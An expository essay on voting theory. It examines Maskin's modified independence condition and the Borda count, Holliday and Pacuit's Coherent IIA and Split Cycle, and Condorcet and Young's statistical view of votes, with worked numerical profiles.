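Suppose each voter has a utility for every candidate, but an observer sees only the rankings. Maskin assumes that the candidates are *exchangeable*, meaning that, as far as the observer knows, any three utilities are equally likely to belong to x, y and z in any order. Writing u(x) for a voter's utility for x, and E for the expected value, he derives

> E(|u(x) − u(y)|, given z between x and y) > E(|u(x) − u(y)|, given z not between them).

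If a voter's utilities for x, y and z are 10, 7 and 0 in some order, then x and y are 10 apart when z is in the middle, 3 apart when z is last, and 7 apart when z is first. For any three different numbers, the gap between x and y is largest when z is in the middle. Exchangeability makes each set of three numbers equally likely in all three cases, so the average gap is also largest when z is in the middle.

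With three candidates, the same reasoning supports the Borda count's points. If z is not in the middle, it is equally likely to be first or last, so this voter's expected gap is the average of 7 and 3, which is 5, half the gap of 10 when z is in the middle. The Borda count also halves the gap, from 2 points to 1. With four or more candidates, a gap of two places need not be worth twice a gap of one.

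A complete ballot also shows whether z is first or last, but Maskin points out that the observer can't infer from exchangeability alone which position goes with the larger gap. If most voters love one candidate and dislike the other two about equally, the gap below first place is larger. A rule that gave extra points for first place would then reflect intensity better than the Borda count.

Maskin defends exchangeability by supposing that society chooses its voting rule long before using it. At that point nobody knows who x, y and z will be, so there is no reason to expect voters to see any two of them as especially alike.

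### Modified IIA

Maskin replaces IIA with **modified IIA**. If every voter ranks x and y in the same order in two profiles, with the same number of candidates between them in both, the social ranking of x and y must be the same. The condition does not apply to his two profiles, because 45 voters have one candidate between x and y in the first and none in the second. The Borda count always satisfies modified IIA, because the gap in points between x and y on a ballot depends only on their order and the number of candidates between them.

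Plurality still fails in the earlier vote-splitting example (40 A B C, 25 C B A and 35 B A C). A wins with 40 votes, but if the 25 voters move C to last place, B wins with 60, although C is never between A and B on any ballot. If the groups of 25 and 35 trade sizes, the same change switches the winner from A to B under both runoff rules, so they fail too.

Donald Saari had proposed this condition in the 1990s under the name *intensity IIA*. An earlier draft of Maskin's paper, *Arrow's IIA Condition, May's Axioms, and the Borda Count* (2020), used a weaker version in which the same candidates, not just the same number, must remain between x and y. If a voter changes the ranking x z y w to x w y z, there is still one candidate between x and y, so Saari's condition applies. The draft's version does not, because that candidate is now w instead of z. The published paper uses Saari's condition.

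### The theorem

Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies modified IIA and six other conditions. He assumes that ballots contain no ties and that voters form a continuum, so a profile records what share of the electorate has each ranking.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that fails only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Every profile has a social ranking | Pairwise majority |
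| Modified IIA | Only order and the number of candidates in between can matter | Instant-runoff voting |
| Anonymity | Nothing changes if voters trade ballots | A Borda count that gives some voters more weight |
| Neutrality | Swapping candidates' names on every ballot swaps them in the result | A Borda count with bonus points for one candidate |
| Positive responsiveness | If x gains on y on some ballots, x does not fall against y; if they were tied and some voters switched from y to x, x moves ahead | A tie among all candidates, whatever the ballots |
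| Ranking consistency | If separate groups of voters all produce the same ranking without ties, its top candidate also wins when the groups combine | A three-candidate rule that gives extra weight to common types of ballot |
| Continuity | If x is at least level with y in profiles that get closer and closer to another profile, x is at least level there too | A Borda count that breaks the tie in one special kind of profile |

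The last column shows that the theorem needs every condition, though most of the conditions are mild. Maskin finds that nearly every rule in the literature satisfies ranking consistency, but ranked pairs and minimax do so only with three candidates.

A special case shows how the proof works. Suppose voters can submit only x y z, y z x or z x y, the three rankings that make up a majority cycle. If a third of the voters submit each one, x and y must tie. Suppose x ranked above y instead. Replacing x with y, y with z and z with x on every ballot produces the same three rankings in the same proportions, so by anonymity the result is unchanged. By neutrality, y must also rank above z in that result. Making the replacement again puts z above x, which creates a cycle, and a ranking can't contain one. The same argument shows that y cannot rank above x.

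Voters who submit x y z or z x y all rank x directly above y. By modified IIA, moving voters between these groups cannot affect how x and y compare, so x and y tie whenever exactly two thirds of the voters prefer x. Positive responsiveness then puts x ahead if more than two thirds prefer x, and y ahead if fewer do.

The Borda count has the same threshold, because everyone who prefers y to x ranks z between them and so gives y a lead of 2 points. In the earlier cycle of 100 voters (40 A B C, 35 B C A and 25 C A B), 65 prefer A to B, just short of two thirds, so B leads A by 110 points to 105. On these ballots, the order of two candidates determines how many candidates are between them, so modified IIA is the same as Arrow's IIA, and the Borda count satisfies both.

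When voters can submit all six rankings, symmetry no longer determines the result for every profile. Maskin shows that if x and y have equal Borda scores, the profile is equivalent, for comparing those two, to a mixture of symmetrical profiles in which every candidate ties. In one of these, half the voters rank x z y and half rank y z x. Maskin cannot combine them directly using ranking consistency, which applies only to rankings without ties. He therefore changes each profile slightly so that x is just ahead, combines them, and then does the same with y just ahead. As the changes shrink to zero, continuity implies that x and y tie.

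### Finite electorates and rules other than Borda

Maskin left open how far the theorem extends to a finite number of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, proved a version for finitely many voters. They replace continuity with the condition that the result not be too sensitive to a small change in voters' preferences.

In *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, Gendler (2024) constructed a three-candidate rule that satisfies modified IIA but differs from the Borda count. It sorts the ballots into two groups, one with x y z, y z x and z x y, and the other with x z y, z y x and y x z. It calculates the difference in Borda points between x and y within each group, then gives the larger group slightly more weight. With 31 voters, each group's weight is 62 plus the number of voters in it.

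Suppose 19 voters rank x directly above y, 8 rank y above x with z in between, and 4 rank y directly above x. The first 27 voters belong to one group and the last 4 to the other. In the larger group, x leads by 19 − 16 = 3 points, and in the smaller group y leads by 4, so the Borda count puts y ahead by 1. Gendler's rule multiplies the 3 by 89 and the 4 by 66, which puts x ahead by 267 to 264. The rule satisfies modified IIA because, with three candidates, the order of x and y and the number of candidates between them are enough to identify a ballot's group.

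This loophole exists only with three candidates. Gendler (2024) proved in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* that with four or more, the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto condition. The result holds for finite and infinite electorates and does not require ranking consistency or continuity. If a weak form of positive responsiveness replaces the Pareto condition, the only other possible rule is one that always produces a tie.

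Anyone who accepts modified IIA will therefore find it hard to avoid the Borda count. But the theorems do not provide a reason to accept modified IIA. The case for it depends on whether the number of candidates a voter ranks between x and y is good evidence of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other.

### Other reasons for a candidate to be in the middle

In the first 45/55 profile, x and z are next to each other on all 100 ballots, so they are clones. This suggests that they have a lot in common, perhaps because they belong to the same party. The 45 voters may then have put z second because z resembles x, which gives no reason to think that they care more about the choice between x and y than the other 55 do.

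Modified IIA prevents a rule from taking this into account. Suppose the 55 voters moved z to the top, changing their ranking to z y x. Then x and z would no longer appear alike from the ballots, but every voter would still have the same number of candidates between x and y. Any rule that satisfies modified IIA must therefore rank x and y the same way in both cases. The Borda count puts x 35 points ahead of y each time.

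Exchangeability is also doubtful when parties choose candidates with the voting rule in mind. Even if nobody knows the candidates' names when society adopts the Borda count, everyone can predict that a party will gain by nominating a slightly worse copy of its own candidate. The number of candidates between x and y may then reflect how many people each party nominated.

Voters can also insincerely rank candidates between two others. Holliday and Pacuit give an example in which one voter ranks three candidates between x and y, while three voters rank y directly above x. The Borda count puts x ahead of y by one point, although three of the four voters prefer y. The first voter may strongly prefer x to y, or may just have noticed that this ballot would help x.

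The second 45/55 profile is open to the same tactic. With sincere ballots, y beats x by 155 points to 145. If 11 of the 45 voters who rank the candidates x y z submit x z y instead, y falls to 144 points and x wins. If all 45 do so, the ballots are identical to those in the first profile, so officials cannot tell a strong preference from a tactical vote. The 55 y voters can then retaliate by submitting y z x. In that case y wins with 110 points, and z, whom every voter sincerely ranks last, finishes second with 100, ahead of x with 90.

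Maskin accepts that voters sometimes have a reason to misreport their rankings, but thinks exaggeration is a worse problem with rated ballots. This may be a good reason to prefer rankings to ratings, but it does not make a tactical ranking good evidence of strength of preference. He also notes a result by Barbie, Puppe and Tasnádi that, with three candidates, the Borda count is strategy-proof essentially only when voters are limited to the three rankings of a cycle.

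The inference from rankings to strength of preference is more convincing when a panel ranks grant applications that arrived independently and no panel member has a stake in the result. Even then, the panel has to accept the Borda count's scale. Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, point out that rules of this kind arbitrarily assign utilities by rank and assume that all voters share them. Under the Borda count, one voter who ranks x two places above y cancels out two voters who rank y one place above x. Maskin observes that none of his conditions is stated in terms of comparisons between people, and that this comparison between voters follows only when the conditions are combined.

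Nitzan and Nitzan also try to measure what society loses by following either the majority or the Borda count when the two disagree about a pair. The loss from following the majority is the Borda lead it overrides, divided by the Borda leader's score. The loss from following the Borda count is the majority's margin, divided by the number of voters in the majority. In the first 45/55 profile, the loss is 35/145, or 24%, from following the majority and 10/55, or 18%, from following the Borda count, so the Borda count does better.

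However, they find that majority rule does better than the Borda count when averaged over possible profiles. This is weak evidence against Borda, because the comparison gives equal weight to two fractions that measure different things, and the averages depend on how likely each profile is. The same approach also favours plurality over majority rule, despite plurality's problems with vote splitting.

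### Does modified IIA prevent spoilers?

Modified IIA rules out spoilers in Maskin's narrow sense, which covers only losers who change the result when some voters move them from last place to first. Such a move doesn't change how many candidates each voter ranks between any two others, so modified IIA requires the social ranking of those two to stay the same.

Maskin bases this definition on plurality and runoff elections, so it leaves out candidates who change the result because some voters rank them between the others, as happened with Jack in Condorcet's election. In the first 45/55 profile, nobody ranks z first, so Maskin says the argument against spoilers does not apply. But if z withdraws, y beats x by 55 votes to 45, so z is a spoiler by the ordinary definition.

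Holliday and Pacuit reject Maskin's 2020 claim that modified IIA prevents vote splitting. They argue that the condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for good protection against spoilers. To show that it is not sufficient, they use an election in which two voters rank the candidates c b a and three rank them a c b. The Borda count, which satisfies modified IIA, elects c with 7 points to a's 6 and b's 2, although a would beat c by 3 votes to 2 without b. This result violates both independence of clones and immunity to spoilers. Split Cycle satisfies both conditions but violates modified IIA, so modified IIA is not necessary either.

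Holliday and Pacuit's example has the same pattern as the first 45/55 profile. In both, a minority ranks a losing candidate between the other two, and the majority ranks that candidate last. Maskin uses the pattern to show why a rule should respond to intensity of preference, while they use it to show how the Borda count creates a spoiler.

A defender of the Borda count could reply that z does not spoil anything, because ranking z lets voters show how strongly they feel about x and y. But when z withdraws, y now wins, even though the 45 voters feel just as strongly about x and y as before. If their opinion of z was good evidence of that strength before the withdrawal, it still is afterwards, but the Borda count no longer uses it. The influence of a strong preference therefore depends on who else is running.

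## The objection that the whole election is relevant

Maskin's objection concerns what a ballot reveals about the individual voter. Two other arguments against IIA would apply even if every voter felt equally strongly. According to both, the comparison of A and B should sometimes depend on how each does against C.

### An orderly profile and a balanced cycle

In Holliday and Pacuit's approach, a voting rule determines which candidates *defeat* which others, and the undefeated candidates win. Their main example against IIA uses three equal groups of voters, here with 100 in each.

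| Number of voters | Orderly profile | Balanced cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | A B C | A B C |
| 100 | B A C | B C A |
| 100 | C A B | C A B |

In the orderly profile, A beats both rivals by 200 votes to 100, and B beats C by the same score. It seems safe to say that A defeats B. In the second profile, the middle group has moved C above A. A still beats B and B still beats C, but C now beats A, all by 200 to 100.

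A rule that treats voters alike and candidates alike cannot have A defeat B in the cycle, because by the symmetry argument from the proof of Maskin's theorem, every candidate would then be defeated and nobody would win. But no voter has changed their order of A and B, so Arrow's IIA requires the same result between A and B in both profiles. Holliday and Pacuit call this requirement "The Fallacy of IIA".

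A defender of IIA could deny that A defeats B in the orderly profile. The earlier two-thirds rule does this, since 200 votes out of 300 is not *more* than two thirds. But the majority needed for a defeat rises with the number of candidates. Suppose ten equal groups rank ten candidates in the same circular order, each group starting with a different one. Then 90% of voters prefer each candidate to the next, and equal treatment again rules out any defeat between them. Under IIA, a 90% majority would then be too small for a defeat in any ten-candidate election, even if one candidate had such a majority over every other.

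Holliday and Kelley (2021), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, turn the argument into a general model. A's *advantage* over B depends only on how voters rank those two, and could simply be A's margin. The *standard* that it has to exceed depends on the rest of the profile:

> A defeats B when advantage(A, B) > standard(A, B).

They compare this with calling someone tall, which depends on who else is in the comparison as well as on the person's height.

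In this model, the rest of the election can cancel A's defeat of B but cannot reverse it. The standard is never below zero, and B's advantage over A is the negative of A's over B. If A leads by 100 votes, B's advantage is −100, which is below any possible standard. The model therefore does not justify plurality's reversal in the earlier seven-voter example, where B ranked above A in one profile and below A in the other.

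### When a single swap matters

Patty and Penn defended IIA on the grounds that it is equivalent to a condition about one voter swapping two neighbouring candidates. Holliday and Pacuit reply that with only one voter in each group, their two profiles differ by a single such swap. The middle voter changes B A C to B C A, which turns an orderly profile into a balanced cycle.

With 300 voters the change takes 100 swaps, but the reply still works. If A defeats B at the start and not at the end, that result must change at one of the swaps, and every swap involves only A and C. Under Split Cycle, it changes at the last swap. After 99 swaps, C beats A by 98 votes, less than the 100-vote margins of the other two wins, so the rule discards C's win and A still defeats B. The hundredth swap makes all three margins equal, so all three candidates tie.

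Any rule that gives the natural result on the first profile and treats the candidates alike in the second must have a point where one voter's opinion of A and C settles how A compares with B, even though this still looks odd.

The same reasoning can make a result between two other candidates relevant. Suppose four equal groups rank the candidates A B C D, B C D A, C D A B and D A B C. A beats B by three to one, but the profile is a balanced cycle, so A cannot defeat B. If D beat C and every other margin stayed the same, the cycle would disappear and A could defeat B. This conflicts with Rubinstein's principle that the contest between C and D is irrelevant to the ranking of A and B, but not with the weaker version that Holliday uses, which only forbids such a change from replacing A with B as the sole winner.

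### Coherent IIA

Holliday and Pacuit keep as much of Arrow's condition as they think cycles allow. Their replacement, **Coherent IIA**, covers changes to a profile that leave every voter's order of x and y the same. If x defeated y before the change, x must still defeat y afterward, provided the change only removes other candidates or shrinks or erases other head-to-head wins.

Changes of this kind cannot create or strengthen a cycle. The step from the orderly profile to the balanced cycle is a different kind of change because it turns C's loss to A into a win, so A need not still defeat B afterward.

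Unlike Arrow's version, Coherent IIA covers the removal of candidates, so it applies directly to spoilers. If a rule satisfies Coherent IIA, treats all voters equally and all candidates equally, and never penalises a candidate for gaining votes in a two-candidate election, then x can defeat y only if a majority prefers x to y. This is because x must still defeat y when all the other candidates are removed. The Borda count violates this majority condition in Maskin's first 45/55 profile, where it ranks x above y although 55 of the 100 voters prefer y.

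Suppose W wins, and then N joins the race, but a majority prefers W to N. N cannot defeat W. If some other candidate defeated W, that candidate would also have to defeat W without N in the race, but nobody defeated W before N joined. So W still wins, which is the condition earlier called stability for winners.

The main theorem combines Coherent IIA with five other conditions:

- The rule treats voters alike and candidates alike.
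- There is always at least one undefeated candidate.
- Duplicating every ballot never cancels a defeat.
- With two candidates, a candidate who defeats the other still does so after gaining a vote.
- Adding two voters with exactly opposite ballots changes no defeats.

Split Cycle satisfies all six conditions. Every defeat under any other rule that satisfies them is also a defeat under Split Cycle, so Split Cycle is the most decisive rule that meets the conditions.

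The 100-voter cycle illustrates the proof. A beats B by 30 votes, B beats C by 50 and C beats A by 20. Suppose C defeats A under some rule that meets the conditions. By Coherent IIA, C must still defeat A if the other two margins shrink to 20. But the cycle is then balanced, and no candidate can defeat another in a balanced cycle, so C cannot defeat A. The same method does not rule out A's defeat of B, because balancing the cycle would require C's margin over A to grow from 20 to 30, and Coherent IIA covers only reductions. The conditions on duplicated and opposite ballots ensure that suitable ballots exist for each step.

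Without the demand for decisiveness, the six conditions do not single out Split Cycle, because a rule under which no candidate ever defeats another also satisfies them. Schulze's rule and ranked pairs are more decisive than Split Cycle, but they violate Coherent IIA.

### Votes as evidence of a correct order

Condorcet often treated voting as a way to discover the truth. Suppose one of two options is better, and each voter independently has a 60% chance of recognising it. Each vote by which an option leads multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. In Young's example, a 55–45 vote is about 58 times more likely if the leading option is the better one.

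With three options, votes about C can also be evidence about A and B. Young illustrates this with a cycle from Condorcet's *Essai*, imagining sixty voters judging which policy would reduce crime most per dollar. A is hiring more police, B is longer prison sentences and C is training for ex-convicts. Condorcet's ballots were as follows.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 23 | A B C |
| 17 | B C A |
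| 2 | B A C |
| 10 | C A B |
| 8 | C B A |

The majorities form a cycle, in which A leads B 33–27, B leads C 42–18 and C leads A 35–25. The model assumes that one ranking is correct and that each voter judges each pair correctly with probability p, independently of other voters and other pairs. The sixty voters make 180 pairwise judgments. If s of them agree with a given ranking, the probability of these votes, supposing that ranking is correct, is proportional to

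> pˢ(1 − p)¹⁸⁰⁻ˢ.

For the ranking A B C, s is 33 + 42 + 25 = 100. The last column below assumes that accuracy is 60% and that all six rankings were equally likely before the vote.

| Ranking | Judgments that agree | Probability of being correct |
|---|---|---|
| B C A | 104 | 82.3% |
| A B C | 100 | 16.2% |
| B A C | 94 | 1.4% |
| C A B | 86 | 0.06% |
| C B A | 80 | below 0.01% |
| A C B | 76 | below 0.01% |

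A has a 92% chance of being better than B based on the 33–27 vote alone, but B has an 84% chance of being better than A based on all the votes. If A is better than B, the majority must have been wrong about B against C, about C against A, or both. Correcting the smaller of those errors means overruling a lead of 10 votes, whereas putting B above A overrules a lead of only 6.

Suppose all sixty voters move C to the bottom and keep their order of A and B. A's chance of being better than B returns to 92%. Young's rule, which chooses the most likely ranking and is the same as Kemeny's, therefore violates Arrow's IIA. It also reverses the order of A and B, which Holliday and Kelley's model never allows. Split Cycle also elects B in Condorcet's example, but only because C defeats A; neither A nor B defeats the other.

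The statistical argument applies even without a cycle. Suppose 21 voters rank the options A B C, 10 rank them A C B, 20 rank them B C A and 10 rank them C B A. A beats each rival by 31 to 30, and B beats C by 41 to 20. The most likely ranking is A B C. However, B is almost certainly better than C, and two of the three rankings that place B above C put B first. If voters judge each pair correctly 60% of the time, B has a 52.6% chance of being the best option and A has a 47.4% chance, although a majority of voters rank A first. Someone who wanted the option most likely to be best, rather than the top of the most likely ranking, would choose B over A, the Condorcet winner.

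### Saari's claim about lost information

Donald Saari has argued that comparing candidates pair by pair discards the fact that each voter's ranking is transitive. Three voters who rank the candidates A B C, B C A and C A B produce a cycle in which every result is 2 to 1. Three voters with inconsistent preferences would produce the same cycle if two of them preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and the third preferred the opposite in each pair. The cycle describes the second group fairly because most of its members have those preferences, whereas nobody in the first group does. But a rule that treats voters alike and decides each pair only from the votes on that pair must give both groups the same results. Saari therefore blames Arrow's theorem on IIA, which prevents a rule from using the voters' consistency.

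Condorcet's statistical model has the same flaw, because voters who judge each pair independently will sometimes contradict themselves. The lecture notes *The Epistemic Approach to Voting* (Singh and de Raaij, 2026) describe a model without this flaw. In the *Mallows model*, every ballot is a consistent ranking, and each pair on which it disagrees with the correct ranking multiplies the ballot's probability by a fixed factor. The most likely ranking is still the one that agrees with the most pairwise judgments. With a factor of 2/3, which corresponds to 60% accuracy, the probabilities in the crime example do not change.

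Saari's claim is therefore a good objection to deciding each pair in isolation, but not to using pairwise totals. The Borda count, which he favours, also depends only on those totals, and it gives both groups of three voters a three-way tie.

But he has a more specific argument for the Borda count. Three ballots that form a balanced cycle amount to a tie, so he thinks they should cancel out. Condorcet's election with Peter, Paul and Jack contains eleven such sets of three, ten running in one direction and one in the other. Removing those 33 ballots leaves 20 voters who rank the candidates Peter, Paul, Jack and 28 who rank them Paul, Peter, Jack. Paul now beats Peter, and Paul is also the Borda winner among all 81 voters.

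This reply to Condorcet is ingenious, but equal treatment does not require cancelling the 33 ballots. They produce a tie if nobody else votes, but that does not mean they should have no effect on a contest between Peter and Paul, because those 33 voters prefer Peter by 21 to 12. Cancelling their ballots discards that preference because of where they ranked Jack. Holliday and Pacuit's conditions require only pairs of exactly opposite ballots to cancel, and these balance in every pair of candidates.

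### How much depends on cycles

One answer to Holliday and Pacuit is that their argument concerns only profiles with cycles. This is right about how a rule should treat profiles without cycles, where pairwise majority gives a consistent result and Split Cycle agrees with it on every pair. Public elections nearly always have a Condorcet winner, so the argument would rarely affect who wins one.

But the answer does not save Arrow's condition, which requires every orderly profile to give the same result between A and B as the cyclic profiles with the same votes on that pair. Even if the balanced cycle never occurred, IIA would still prevent A from defeating B in the orderly profile. A defender could limit the condition to profiles without cycles, but the voting rule would still need a way to handle profiles with them.

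Cycles also matter more when a group needs a full ranking of many options. *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems* (2023) reports how often pairwise majorities fail to be transitive in simulations with 10,000 voters.

| Number of candidates | Every ranking equally likely for each voter | Every division of voters among the rankings equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 24.1% |
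| 5 | 48.9% | 46.7% |
| 6 | 68.6% | 67.1% |

These figures include cycles among losing candidates, and real opinions are much less varied than random ones, so the figures are a poor guide to how often an election lacks a Condorcet winner. They do show how quickly cycles can become more common as the number of options grows.

### Whether there is a correct order

The statistical argument assumes that the question voters face has a correct answer. Young thinks this assumption suits juries, central bankers who share a target and company directors choosing a chief executive, but not disagreements about values. He defends the same rule for those disagreements as a compromise between the voters' rankings. That may be a good reason to use the rule, but it doesn't make votes about C evidence about A and B.

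The argument also assumes that the correct order is transitive. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* develops a model in which it need not be. If the question is which of three chess players would beat which, the true answer may be a cycle. Unless the results of some pairs make others more likely, A's results against C are then no evidence about A against B, and the 33–27 vote is the only evidence about that pair. Crime reduction per dollar is a single number for each policy, so ranking policies by it does give a transitive order. The assumption that voters make mistakes independently is harder to defend, since people who rely on the same news may make the same mistakes.

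Other options can be relevant even when there is no correct answer, at least in welfare economics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by the economist Marc Fleurbaey in which Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. The division is *envy-free* if neither would rather have the other's fruit. To check this, we need to know whether either of them would prefer the division in which they swap baskets. A social ranking that favours envy-free divisions must therefore use preferences about a third option, which IIA forbids. Elections rarely raise this question, because candidates are not divisions of goods among the voters.

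### Influence for losing candidates

Another answer to both arguments is that C can lose and still change the winner if results against C count. In the crime example, B wins with C on the ballot, but A beats B by 33 to 27 if officials remove C and recount the ballots.

On the statistical view, if a court ruled out policy C after the vote, the council should keep its original ranking and adopt B, because the judgments about C would be as informative as before. This position is consistent for a panel of impartial experts. It is much riskier in a contested election, where voters may misreport their opinion of C. If three of the ten voters who rank the policies C A B submitted A C B instead, A B C would agree with 103 judgments and B C A with 101. The council would then adopt A instead of B, those three voters' last choice.

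The danger also depends on how a rule uses the extra information. In an example of Young's with 100 voters and six options, A beats every other option head to head, and three of the six are weak. The Borda count ranks the three strong options C, A, B, but reverses that order to B, A, C when the weak options are removed. Kemeny's rule ranks them A, B, C in both cases. Split Cycle also limits the influence of other candidates, who can cancel X's defeat of Y only by completing a cycle in which every other win is at least as large as X's win over Y.
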